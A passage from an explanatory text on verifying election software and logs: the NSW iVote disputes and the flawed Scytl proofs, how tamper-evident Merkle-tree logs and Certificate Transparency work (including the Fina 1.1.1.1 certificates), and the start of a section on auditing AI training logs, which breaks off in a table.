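The Commission maintained that the researchers had overstated the danger. On the advice of its security auditors, it said that the kind of attack the researchers had demonstrated required a high level of expertise and several preconditions. It compared the likelihood to that of "a malicious postman replacing a postal vote". *Manageable risk* (Easton, 2015) reported that Brightwell took a similar view of the publicised risks.

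The researchers replied that an attacker could have exploited the flaw under realistic and widespread conditions. In their 2017 submission, Teague and colleagues added that the comparison with paper leaves out scale, because one person can automate online fraud and commit it from anywhere.

The Commission also relied on several layers of defence, including the verification service, which it said would reveal a large attack. This was its best argument, since a flaw in the voting page matters much less if people would notice its effects. But the check has to work even when somebody has tampered with the page, and tampering makes the instructions and the receipt unreliable.

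Halderman and Teague said secrecy was why nobody had pointed out these weaknesses before the election. In its 2016 written replies to parliament, *NSWEC answers to Questions on Notice*, the NSW Electoral Commission refused to publish iVote's source code. It argued that selected specialists could provide the same benefits without the added risk and cost. Two outside experts had reviewed the code, and a university course built around trying to hack iVote had found "nothing of significance". Norwegian officials had advised that publishing their own code had been an expensive distraction.

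These reviews have some value, but the Commission's security reviews before the election missed the flaw in the live voting page. Expert review also gave the political parties nothing they could examine for themselves. In the NSW Parliament's *Administration of the 2015 NSW Election and Related Matters* (2016), a hearing transcript, Labor's state secretary Kaila Murnain said that the party had sent people to watch the iVote count and that "it was simply in a computer".

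### The Wilkins inquiry

The parliamentary committee recommended an independent inquiry and said the state should use iVote in 2019 only if the government had addressed its security concerns. Roger Wilkins, advised by three experts, delivered the resulting report in May 2018.

Wilkins called end-to-end verification the "gold standard" for voting systems. He found that people who disagreed about whether voters should trust iVote largely agreed that it did not adequately incorporate this standard. Scytl said its system met the standard. Wilkins did not try to settle the technical argument, but he described the Commission's processes for verification, monitoring and auditing as opaque and said it was critical to make them clear.

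Wilkins nevertheless judged iVote's security adequate, given how few people used it and the improvements the Commission was planning. He reasoned that for a fraud to succeed, someone had to want to tamper with iVote, be able to do so, and escape discovery. He considered each fairly unlikely, and all three together much less likely. He took seriously the argument from Teague and colleagues that manipulation could be both large and undetectable, but thought it gave too much weight to what was possible in theory and too little to what was likely. He also pointed out that some people who had disabilities or lived far from a polling place might have no safer alternative.

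The weak point in this reasoning is the third probability, the chance that the fraud escapes discovery. If each probability were 10%, the chance of an undetected fraud would be 1 in 1,000. But anyone able to alter votes through the voting page could also have interfered with the instructions and receipts that voters needed to detect the fraud. If that raised the chance of escaping discovery to 90%, the overall risk would rise to 9 in 1,000. Wilkins gave no percentages, so these are only illustrations, but they show how much his conclusion depends on detection working independently of the attack.

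Wilkins expected detection to come partly from outside iVote. He argued that if its results differed greatly from those of similar voters elsewhere, parties and election analysts would ask why. A similar difference had already appeared in 2015, when Labor received about 25% of first preferences for the upper house through iVote and more than 30% on paper, according to Teague and colleagues. Analysts noticed, and Murnain attributed the difference to Labor's position on the electronic ballot, which would not have fitted on most voters' first screen.

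That may well be right, but iVote users also differed from other voters, and Teague and colleagues say nobody has convincingly explained the gap. An unusual result is a reason to ask questions, but investigators need better records to answer them.

iVote's small scale also offers limited reassurance. It took about 6% of all votes in 2015, but the margin for the last upper-house seat equalled only about 1% of the iVote total. Wilkins himself warned that security would have to improve substantially if use grew, and parliament had already widened eligibility for future elections.

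He made two recommendations directly relevant to the problems of 2015. The first was for the Commission to publish, after each election, how many votes people cast, how many they verified, and the results of those checks. This would begin to supply the missing baseline.

The second was that the Commission should consider making the check a compulsory part of casting an online vote, because only the voter knows what she intended. Some of his advisers and other commentators objected that a sample of checks was enough to show whether the system worked. They also objected that some voters would misremember their preferences and raise false alarms, and others would confirm a wrong vote without paying attention.

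In the earlier example, a compulsory check would make all 3,177 voters whose votes were altered listen to their recorded votes, instead of about 64 of them. It would also prevent anyone from completing a vote too late to check it. But it would not help Anna and Ben, who would each still hear a vote for party A. It also would not help a voter if the verification service and the voting server had both stored the same false vote.

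## What did iVote's 2019 redesign fix, and what could still be faked?

For the March 2019 state election, the New South Wales Electoral Commission gave online voters a smartphone app for checking their votes and added new zero-knowledge proofs to the count. People cast more than 234,000 votes through the redesigned system. That same month, researchers reported that false proofs could pass verification in a Swiss voting system made by Scytl, which also supplied iVote. The Commission announced that iVote shared one of the flaws.

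### A new receipt, a new check and new proofs

The NSW Electoral Commission's *iVote refresh project for the 2019 NSW State election* (2019) sets out the design. The voter's browser encrypted and signed her choices and sent them to the voting system, which returned a receipt. The receipt was now a signed hash of the encrypted vote instead of a 12-digit number, so it would not match the stored vote if someone later swapped that vote for another. The voting system also copied each receipt to a separate assurance system, which supplied the website where voters could look up their receipts from the start of voting, instead of only after the polls closed.

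The browser displayed a QR code along with the receipt. To check her vote, a voter scanned the code with an app on her phone and entered her iVote number and password. The app fetched the encrypted vote from the voting system, decrypted it on the phone and displayed her choices. People who voted by telephone still checked by telephone, but they keyed in 18 digits instead of the 26 that callers needed in 2015.

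The redesign also stopped the receipt website from showing that a voter had cancelled a vote. The receipt for a cancelled vote now stayed valid there, so that she could show it to anyone pressuring her. But because that receipt looked the same as any other, a voter who found her receipt on the website could not conclude that her vote was in the count.

After the polls closed, officials were to check the voting system against the registration records to confirm that every vote belonged to an eligible voter, and then compare the two sets of receipts. They would remove votes that people had replaced, and the iVotes of anyone who had also cast a postal or early vote. Software would then shuffle and re-encrypt the remaining votes, decrypt them, and produce proofs that neither step had changed their content. The shuffle proof was new in 2019.

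Party observers and auditors could watch all this. But the comparison with the registration records relied on identifiers that the Commission planned to destroy immediately afterwards, so that nobody could link a voter to a vote. Anyone who later doubted the comparison could not repeat it and would have to rely on the people who had been in the room.

The voting system also kept what the Commission called "immutable logs" of voters' and administrators' actions. To make later changes detectable, it chained the entries together with digital signatures and message authentication codes (short values that only the holder of a secret key can compute). The Commission acknowledged in a footnote that absolute protection is generally unattainable and that "immutable" described an ideal. It expected the logs to help resolve conflicts, such as a mismatch between the votes cast and those in the ballot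 box. The logs could have helped if an administrator altered old entries, but not if the voting software had logged a false event.

### The second device and the shared supplier

The Commission used the standard names for its checks inconsistently. It called the app a "recorded as cast" check in one chapter and a "cast as intended" check in the next. Researchers would call it a cast-as-intended check, though there is some reason for the other name because the app also fetches the vote from the server. The Commission had less reason to write that "a sensible user interface" and a chance to confirm preferences before submitting could achieve cast-as-intended verification. Researchers would not count this as a check at all, since a tampered voting page also controls its own confirmation screen.

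The Commission argued for the app on the grounds that malware on a voter's computer should not be able to corrupt a check on a different device. This is a good argument, and Estonia's phone app relies on the same reasoning. The Commission also expected that more people would check their votes if they saw a code immediately after voting than the few who had telephoned in 2015.

The app still ran on a separate device, but Scytl supplied both the app and the voting software. In 2015 the Commission had built the telephone service itself, so the program that read votes back had a different author from the program that encrypted them. Voters could not inspect the app's code, because the Commission did not plan to release it until after the election.

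Cryptographers who criticised this arrangement compared it to a puzzle about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A visitor who asks an islander which he is learns nothing when he answers that he is a knight, because a knave would say the same. Likewise, a dishonest supplier's app can report that the supplier's voting page sent the right vote, just as an honest supplier's app would.

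The app can therefore help a voter detect malware on her laptop, but not a fault common to Scytl's two programs. Suppose each has a 1% chance of having changed her vote. If the app then displays the right choices, the chance that malware changed the vote falls to almost zero. The chance that a common fault changed it stays at about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.99), because the app would display the right choices even if it had.

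The browser program and the app could share a fault by accident. If both used a candidate list with two names in the wrong order, the browser would encrypt a vote for the wrong person and the app would translate it back into the name the voter expected. The redesign also didn't add a way to resolve disputes when a voter did see the wrong name.

A checking program from another supplier would have answered much of this objection. The state government later agreed in principle that a different company should carry out the verification if possible, according to iTnews' *NSW govt agrees to open iVote code to public six months prior*. An auditor who reads a training log through software the developer wrote has the same problem as the iVote user, even if she runs it on her own laptop.

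### How a false proof could pass

The proofs of shuffling and decryption were supposed to remove the need to trust Scytl or the Commission with the count. Their weaknesses came to light in Switzerland, where the national postal company, Swiss Post, offered a Scytl system called sVote. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016, and by 2019 Swiss Post was seeking certification for version 2.1, which would allow cantons to offer it to all their voters.

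Swiss rules required sVote 2.1 to have "complete verifiability", which is weaker than end-to-end verifiability because it assumes that at least one server is honest. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, showed that sVote did not meet even this standard. It had several independent errors, each of which would have let someone manipulate votes and still pass verification. Two of these errors were later at issue in the dispute over iVote.

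One flaw was in the shuffle. A server that shuffles encrypted votes commits to the new order, then proves in zero knowledge that it applied that order. The proof is sound only if the server cannot change the order after committing to it. The kind of commitment sVote used depends on a set of public numbers that can have a hidden relationship, called a trapdoor, and anyone who knows the trapdoor can open the commitment to a different value. The numbers must therefore be generated in a way that lets outsiders confirm that nobody could have learned the trapdoor. sVote came with no evidence of how its numbers were generated, so outsiders could not rule out that a server knew the trapdoor.

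A server that did know this secret could replace genuine votes with other properly formed votes and still produce a proof that passed. The number of votes would be right, each one would be for a real candidate, and the false proof would look no different from a true one. Likewise, if an AI developer used this kind of commitment for its training data and chose the public numbers itself, an auditor could not be sure that the commitment prevented the developer from changing the data later.

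The other error was in the decryption proof. In the earlier illustration with two coloured balls, the woman can't cheat because she can't predict her friend's swaps. A published proof has no challenger, so the software generates the challenge by hashing. The hash must cover the whole statement to be proved. If it covers only part, a dishonest prover can learn the challenge and then choose the rest of the statement. sVote's hash left out some of what it should have covered, a mistake cryptographers had described in voting systems years before.

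As a result, a dishonest authority could decrypt a valid vote as nonsense and still publish a proof of correct decryption that passed verification. Unlike votes replaced in the shuffle, these votes would be visible as unreadable entries in the decrypted list, but somebody would have to notice them and treat them as a warning.

Spoiling votes is also a less efficient fraud than switching them. Switching a vote from one of the two leading candidates to the other changes the gap between them by two, while spoiling it changes the gap by only one. To overturn a lead of 1,000 votes, a cheat would have to switch 501 votes or spoil 1,001, and officials should find 1,001 unreadable votes hard to overlook.

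They might still struggle to find the culprit. The same mistake affected the proofs that voters' devices sent with their votes, so a compromised device could submit a nonsense vote while the voter received the return codes she expected. Version 1.0 had this weakness too, so some Swiss voters in real elections had relied on codes that could match even if their votes would later prove unreadable. There is no evidence that anyone exploited this.

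The original proof methods are secure under stated conditions, and both errors arose because sVote did not meet them. Haines and colleagues also noticed that a report written to establish sVote's security described a decryption proof that appeared to be correct, while the specification and the software used a different one. An expert who found nothing wrong with the proof in the report could still have been mistaken about the system.

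### Whether the flaws affected iVote

The Commission quickly confirmed that iVote's shuffling software contained the trapdoor flaw, but said that this "does not affect the use of iVote". According to iTnews' *NSW iVote system may have been vulnerable to voter fraud at election*, the Commission reasoned that the shuffling machine was not physically connected to any other computer. To exploit the flaw, someone would have needed access to the machine itself, the right credentials and the right code to alter its software. The Commission said that Scytl had corrected the flaw.

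When the researchers reported the decryption flaw, the Commission denied that iVote had it. On 25 March 2019, they replied in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, that nobody could check the denial without seeing the source code. For the same reason, they had to take the Commission's word that the patch for the trapdoor worked.

The Commission released the code in July. In November Teague, one of the researchers behind the Swiss findings, published a paper calling the Commission's denial "incorrect". She wrote that iVote's decryption process differed slightly from the Swiss one, but that the same attack worked with a small modification. A corrupt process could turn valid votes into invalid ones and still produce a passing proof.

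Mark Radcliffe, the Commission's director of election innovation, responded that the Commission was now "implementing an improved version of the proof", which Scytl had supplied in October. He said that to fake a proof in this way, an expert would have needed access to the physical machine that decrypted the votes and would have had to get past several other controls. The Commission was confident that this could not have happened during the election.

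Eight months after saying that the flaw did not affect iVote, the Commission installed the new version, in effect accepting that the proof needed repair. Its point about physical access is still relevant to how likely fraud was in 2019, and nobody has found any sign of interference. But limited physical access does not make the proof sound. If voters believe the result because no unauthorised person touched the machine, they are relying on the Commission's staff and locks, as they would with no proof at all.

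Teague also considered a defence based on signatures. The shuffling server signed its output before passing it on, so if verifiers checked that signature, a cheat would need to control both the shuffling and decryption services. She thought this helped only slightly, because she believed that both services ran Scytl's software and that the Commission administered them.

She had reached her conclusion from the written description of iVote's protocol, not from the code. She argued that the description was the right thing to examine because independent observers would use it to write their own checking programs instead of running Scytl's. If the description leaves out a necessary check, every program that follows it will accept the same false proofs.

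### Open code and secret code

The researchers could study sVote because a Swiss ordinance required the code to be easy to obtain online, free of charge, and allowed anyone to examine, modify and run it and publish studies of it. But Swiss Post released the code under an agreement that barred people from publishing a vulnerability for 45 days after their last contact with the owners about it. The researchers did not get the code this way because copies were already circulating online. They then agreed on a publication timetable with Swiss Post and the Federal Chancellery.

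New South Wales had nearly the opposite rule. Section 159(2) of the state's Electoral Act makes it a crime to disclose the source code of a technology-assisted voting system without authorisation, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both (quoted in Teague, 2024, *Submission to the NSW JSCEM inquiry into proposals to increase voter engagement*). Experts could apply to see iVote's code before the 2019 election, but only if they signed a five-year non-disclosure agreement. The Commission cut this to 45 days when it released the code in July, long after the votes had been counted.

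The events of 2019 count against the Commission's earlier view that review by selected specialists was enough. The Commission had again planned for selected experts to review iVote, but the errors came to light because outsiders had examined a related Swiss system. Teague argues that this happened only because Switzerland had the opposite law. One episode can't show how often open review finds what closed review misses, but here the faulty components were the ones meant to convince outsiders.

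No Swiss canton used any version of sVote in the referendum of May 2019 or the federal elections that October. Swiss Post then took over development and published the code of a new version, which three cantons used when they resumed online voting in June 2023. In August 2024 Teague wrote that the Swiss system still relied on paper code sheets, did not support the preferential voting that New South Wales uses, and was difficult for voters with accessibility needs. A redesigned iVote therefore could not simply have copied it.

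New South Wales kept iVote but changed its rules. The government accepted a parliamentary recommendation to release the code at least six months before an election and to limit non-disclosure agreements to what security required. It rejected a proposed panel of technology experts that could publicly recommend against using the system, saying this would undermine the Electoral Commissioner's independence. Teague told iTnews that the changes were a "face-saving rearrangement of deckchairs", partly because they would not require anyone to tell the public about serious problems. Writing to parliament in 2024, she acknowledged that the Commission had become more open in practice, but the criminal offence was still in force.

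### The 2021 outage and the end of iVote

iVote's last election failed for a more ordinary reason. On 4 December 2021 the state used it in local council elections for the first time. The Commission had expected 218,000 users, and 652,983 people voted through it. The NSW Electoral Commission's *Technology assisted voting* (2023), a review of the options after iVote, says that a technical error delayed the login details of people who applied late. Many of them did not receive their details before voting closed. Of those still waiting at the end of election day, 56% had voted in some other way.

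To find out whether this mattered, the Commission ran a thousand simulations of the affected contests, filling in the missing votes with random selections from the votes cast. It concluded that three results might have been different and asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on them. iTnews' *Court orders re-vote in three NSW councils after iVote glitch* reports 34 potentially missing votes in Kempsey, 55 in Singleton and 54 in one ward of Shellharbour.

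The court used a simpler test. In each round of these counts, officials exclude the candidate with the fewest votes and pass those votes on to the remaining candidates. The court compared the margin at each exclusion with the number of people who were approved to use iVote and had not voted by any other means. If a candidate was excluded by 20 votes and there were 34 such people, for example, their votes might have kept that candidate in the race. In all three contests, the number of these people exceeded at least one margin. The court declared the elections void on 5 April 2022, and the councils held new elections on 30 July.

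The outage disenfranchised people, but it was easy to detect. Voters knew that their login details had not arrived, and the Commission could count the missing votes by comparing its list of approved applicants with the list of people who had voted. If a dishonest server had used the trapdoor to replace votes during the shuffle, the totals would have matched and no voter would have noticed.

On 16 March 2022, the day before the court gave its judgment, the Commissioner announced that the state would not use iVote at the 2023 general election. The NSW Electoral Commission's *technology assisted voting interim review report* attributes this decision to the timing of software commissioning. According to ITPro's *NSW ditches e-voting system for 2023 election*, the Commissioner said that concerns about cyber security at earlier elections had not driven the decision. iVote's withdrawal is therefore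 not evidence that the Commission had accepted the cryptographers' criticisms.

The state had first introduced iVote for voters who were blind or had low vision. In 2023, 830 of these voters instead telephoned an operator who recorded their choices, compared with 1,174 who used iVote at the 2019 state election. In surveys they described the phone service as simple and reassuring, but some felt they had lost independence because they had to speak their choices aloud to someone.

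The Commission's 2023 review came closer to the critics' view. It called internet voting a "high-risk channel" and noted that voters and parties did not generally understand how verification worked. It still proposed offering internet voting from 2027 to people who are blind or have low vision, if a secure system, funding and new legislation were available. It assumed up to 4,000 people would use it, and its modelling of the 2015 and 2019 elections suggested that losing as many as 5,000 votes would probably not change a state result.

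The review also proposed a law that would, in specified circumstances, protect an election result even if the technology failed, including when officials could not verify or count votes already cast. It cited the cost of repeating an election and the damage to public trust. Teague replied that the failed election, rather than the decision to repeat it, damages trust, and that no law can make an invalid result valid. She recommended that the state give up internet voting and consider polling-place computers that print a paper ballot for the voter to check.

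The NSW Government's *Electoral Amendment (Technology Assisted Voting at By-elections) Regulation 2024* (2024) keeps telephone voting as the only form of technology-assisted voting at by-elections before the 2027 general election, and limits it to people who are blind or have low vision.

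## What does a tamper-evident log guarantee?

Chaining a log's entries together, as iVote's "immutable" logs did in 2019, lets people detect later changes only if someone outside the operator's control holds an earlier value from the chain. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies this idea at very large scale. In one 2025 case, its logs worked as designed, but nobody noticed a problem for months.

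### From a chain to a tree

In a hash chain, the simplest tamper-evident log, the operator hashes each new entry together with the previous hash. If Xᵢ is entry number *i* and ‖ means joining data end to end, the hash after that entry is

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Suppose a log has eight entries and an auditor holds C₈. If the operator then changes entry 3, C₃ changes, which changes C₄, and so on up to C₈. When the auditor recomputes the chain, the result doesn't match the C₈ she holds.

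Checking a chain is slow because the auditor can't skip entries. To confirm that entry 3 is part of the chain that produced C₈, the auditor has to work through all five entries after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that in a log of 80 million entries, the proof for one randomly chosen entry would contain 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

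They proposed a design based on the Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979. The operator hashes each entry separately, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. For eight entries the tree looks like this, where h₃₄ is the hash of h₃ joined to h₄:

```
                  root
            /              \
        h₁₂₃₄              h₅₆₇₈
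       /     \            /     \
     h₁₂     h₃₄        h₅₆     h₇₈
    /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
   h₁  h₂  h₃  h₄     h₅  h₆  h₇  h₈
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get h₃, and then computes

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the root she already holds, entry 3 is in the log at that position. She doesn't need to see any other entry.

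Proving that an entry is in a log of N entries takes about log₂ N hashes, which is 3 for eight entries, 20 for a million and 27 for 80 million. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. Crosby and Wallach's prototype could prove that any one entry was in a log of 80 million using about 3 kilobytes of data.

At regular intervals the operator publishes a signed summary containing the root, the number of entries and usually the time. The signature prevents the operator from disowning the summary later.

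### Proving that a log has only grown

Suppose the auditor collected a signed summary when the log had six entries. Its root, R₆, was the hash of h₁₂₃₄ joined to h₅₆. The log now has eight entries and a new root, R₈, and the auditor wants to know whether the first six are still the same. The operator sends her h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and she checks two equations:

H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆) = R₆

H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)) = R₈

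The same h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆ appear in both equations. If the operator has altered entry 3 in the meantime, h₁₂₃₄ differs between the old log and the new one. The old value satisfies only the first equation, and the new value satisfies only the second. To satisfy both, the operator would have to find different data with the same hash, which is not feasible. For a log of a million entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

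A tamper-evident log guarantees that if an auditor holds a signed summary of its first *m* entries, the operator cannot change, delete or reorder any of them and still give the auditor a valid proof linking that summary to a later one. This assumes that nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash or forge the operator's signature.

A tamper-evident log guarantees only that tampering can be detected. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop an operator from destroying records it holds. An auditor who holds only a root cannot restore a deleted entry and may not be able to tell which entry the operator changed. For that, she needs her own copies of the entries.

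A summary also does not protect entries written after it. The operator can rewrite those entries until the auditor collects the next summary, so collecting summaries more often leaves less time for this.

Someone also has to ask for the proofs. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", as Crosby and Wallach put it, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a particular summary can safely tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors can reduce the work by checking summaries at random. Like voters' checks, random audits are likely to catch repeated cheating but can easily miss a single important lie. If auditors check one summary in ten, an operator who tampers only once has a 90% chance of escaping detection.

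### Stolen keys and sole custody

An intruder who breaks into the logging computer may steal its keys. A log has forward integrity, a property that Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described in 1997, if the entries written before the break-in remain protected. One way to achieve this is to change the key constantly. Each day the computer uses a secret key to compute a short check value for every entry. At midnight it hashes the key to produce the next day's key, and then destroys the old one:

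kₜ₊₁ = H(kₜ)

An intruder who breaks in on day 10 finds k₁₀ and can compute every later key, so he can forge entries from that day on. But he cannot reverse the hash to recover k₉, so he cannot produce valid check values for rewritten day 9 entries. An auditor who received k₁ at the start can compute all the keys and check every day's entries.

Forward integrity assumes that the operator was honest until the break-in. A dishonest operator knows k₁ from the first day and can keep every key it was supposed to destroy. The method can therefore protect a company's records from a hacker, or from an administrator who turns dishonest later, but it doesn't protect an auditor from the company.

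An operator that holds the only keys and the only copies can rewrite the whole log. In the eight-entry tree, the operator can change entry 3 by recomputing four hashes (h₃, h₃₄, h₁₂₃₄ and the root) and signing once. The new log passes every check, and nobody can show that a different one existed. Likewise, the signatures in iVote's logs could have constrained the key holder only if somebody else had kept earlier values.

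The remedy is to quickly put summaries where the operator can't alter them. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever submits an entry must immediately pass the new summary to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. They also describe Surety, a commercial timestamping service that published its latest hash weekly in a newspaper. Surety would have had to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper to rewrite its history unnoticed.

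### Split views and witnesses

An operator can also give different readers different logs, which researchers call a split view. Suppose it keeps two versions of the eight-entry log that differ only in entry 3, and shows one to an auditor in London and the other to an auditor in Washington. Each auditor receives valid proofs, and each log grows consistently from then on.

If the two auditors compare their summaries, they will find different roots for the same eight entries, both signed by the operator. This is much better evidence than a voter's complaint that her device encrypted the wrong candidate, because a third party can check the two signatures without trusting either auditor. Cox (2019) adds in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* that the operator must maintain the deception forever, since each victim will demand that every later log extend the one she saw. But an auditor who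 is a log's only outside reader has nobody to compare summaries with.

The Certificate Transparency standard became more cautious about split views, in which a log's operator shows different readers inconsistent versions of the log. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) wrote in *Certificate Transparency* that Merkle trees removed the need to trust logs blindly, because readers who compared roots could efficiently detect a split view. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) acknowledged that an operator could circumvent the auditing this way, and concluded that users had to treat each log as a "trusted third party". The mathematics had not changed, and neither version defined a way for readers to exchange roots.

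Independent witnesses can make the comparison routine. A witness organisation keeps the last summary it saw and signs a new one after the operator proves that it extends the old one. Readers accept a summary only if it carries enough witness signatures. The OmniWitness network has done this for several logs, including those for Android software and Go programming language packages, according to Transparency.dev, a site for people who build such systems.

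How well witnesses prevent conflicting summaries depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers accept any summary that three have signed. Two conflicting summaries then need six signatures. An honest witness will sign only one of the two, but a dishonest witness can sign both, so four honest witnesses and one dishonest one can supply all six. If readers require four signatures, two conflicting summaries need eight, and the operator can get only seven even if two witnesses are dishonest. However, the stricter rule makes the log easier to stop, because readers won't accept new summaries while two witnesses are offline. The cryptographers who lost the results of their 2025 election because one trustee lost a key faced the same trade-off.

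A witness needs only roots and proofs, so a company could use witnesses without showing them its entries. For the same reason, witnesses can't judge what the entries contain. Transparency.dev gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses could not tell whether the firmware (the software built into devices) was legitimate.

Witnesses matter most where one organisation both writes the entries and runs the log. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda points out that newer transparency logs, which also have stronger protection against split views, usually work this way. In Certificate Transparency, certificate issuers are formally separate from log operators, although some companies both issue certificates and run logs.

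In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) proposes hash-chained records for AI systems and proves a property called "non-equivocation". The proof shows only that two different histories cannot end in the same hash. An operator could still sign two different hashes and show them to different people.

### Certificate Transparency in practice

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site's name or address. If an authority fails to check, someone else can obtain a certificate and impersonate the site. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare says in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates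 for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that this attack motivated Certificate Transparency.

Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and the log operator returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Many browsers reject a certificate without receipts from at least two logs, so a dishonest authority would need help from more than one operator to keep a certificate hidden. Five organisations (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo) run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, according to the internet security publisher Feisty Duck. Anyone can read the logs, and website owners or monitoring services search them for certificates that the owners did not request.

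In the original design, the receipt is only the operator's promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that operators of important logs have missed that deadline several times. Even when everyone follows the rules, the 2021 standard allows a wrongly issued certificate to be used for up to twice the permitted delay before auditors can see it.

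Growth has also strained the system. Let's Encrypt, where Aas works, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its older logs cost nearly seven figures a year to run, and each of their databases held 7 to 10 terabytes. Readers who tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it, so operators imposed limits, which slowed the monitoring that the logs exist to support.

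A newer design addresses both problems. Operators publish the tree as ordinary files, which are cheap to store and copy, and add each certificate to the log before issuing the receipt. In November 2025, Google Chrome's team thought operators had adopted the design quickly enough to propose dropping its requirement for a receipt from at least one older log (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its older logs that December, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only the newer kind as in operation.

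### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

On 3 September 2025, Zhang told a public mailing list that Fina, Croatia's Financial Agency, had issued certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 (*Incident Report*, 2025). Cloudflare uses that address for a public service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Zhang listed three certificates, all still valid. Cloudflare then searched the logs and found twelve that Fina had issued without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

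By Cloudflare's timeline, Fina revoked five of the certificates within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven remained valid for anywhere from nine days to more than three months. To exploit one, an attacker would have needed its secret key and a way to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1, and the victim's device would have had to trust Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina said it had made an error while entering addresses for an internal test. It also said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this.

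All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Zhang's report came more than 18 months after the first one. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice them, since it runs its own logs and a service that warns customers about certificates they did not request. It gave three reasons for missing them. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, its other alerts were not filtered well enough for staff to keep up, and because there were too many alerts, it had not turned them on for all of its own domains. Staff also misjudged two private reports in the days before they saw Zhang's message.

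In this case the logs preserved evidence well but did much less to prompt anyone to examine it. Once Cloudflare started investigating, it identified nine of the certificates within an hour. By the next day, contributors to Zhang's thread had found other suspect Fina certificates in the logs, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and several for private network addresses that no public authority should certify.

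### What no log supplies

A tamper-evident log does not guarantee that its entries are true. Fina issued certificates stating that a fictional company called TEST D.D. controlled 1.1.1.1, and the log operators accurately recorded these false certificates, as they were supposed to. Crosby and Wallach accept the same limit in their design. A malicious participant can insert "garbage", and the design ensures only that nobody can secretly hide or alter it afterwards.

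Something outside the log also has to ensure that it is complete. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one", because most programs that use its address service, unlike browsers, accept unlogged certificates. Fina's certificates would still have worked with those programs if Fina had left them out of the logs. The logs are nearly complete for ordinary websites because an unlogged certificate is of little use there. Since June 2026, Chrome has also required the authorities it trusts to log every website certificate. DigiCert now logs even its test certificates and no longer lets customers opt out. But Chrome did not trust Fina, so Chrome's new rule would not have covered the twelve certificates.

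The operator can also use a tree to prove a narrower kind of completeness. Crosby and Wallach describe an extension in which whoever submits an entry can flag it as important, and the operator marks every hash above a flagged entry and includes the marks in the hashing. If entries 3 and 6 are the only flagged ones among the eight, the operator can show an auditor those two entries along with unmarked hashes for the rest of the tree. The auditor then knows she has seen every flagged entry in the log, but not whether someone failed to flag an important entry or never submitted it.

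The logs also depend on readers who look for the right thing. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) describes well-implemented transparency logs as a reliable way for users to spot inconsistencies. That fairly describes the proofs, but Fina's certificates created no inconsistency in the logs. Only someone who knew, or had reason to suspect, that Cloudflare had not requested the certificates could recognise them as wrong.

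Finally, readers have to agree on what an entry means. A signed record can easily seem to prove more than it does. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, makes this point about a system that would record which AI model and scoring rules processed a grant application, since such a record cannot show that the score was fair. In the Croatian case, Fina described the appearance of its test certificates in public logs as a result of its error. Cloudflare replied that the error was signing certificates for an address Fina did not control, and that publishing test certificates is not an error. When Fina revoked the certificates, it used a code meaning that the holder had ceased operation, although industry rules called for a different one. Anyone sorting the records by that code would have mistaken the twelve revocations for routine closures.

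## How could an auditor check that a training log is true?

A log can preserve a false entry perfectly, as the Certificate Transparency logs did with Fina's certificates. Suppose a developer logs that run 14 used only data set D. An auditor can test this by repeating part of the training from a saved checkpoint, using the code and the declared data, and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint. So far researchers have made this work on small models and on fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a modest amount of further training.

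### Shavit's proposal

In 2023 Shavit described how an auditor could check the log of a large training run whose developer may be lying. While a model trains, each chip's memory holds millions or billions of its current weights. The data, settings and code almost entirely determine these weights, so Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to invent a different training history that leads to the same weights.

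At random moments, a chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip, compute a fingerprint (a hash) of the weights in its memory, and store the hash where only the firmware can write. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could prepare for it. The developer keeps the training transcript, and the developer and auditor then act in a fixed order.

| When | What the developer does | What the chips or the auditor do |
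|---|---|---|
| Before training | Commits to the settings and the data | The chips log the hash of this commitment |
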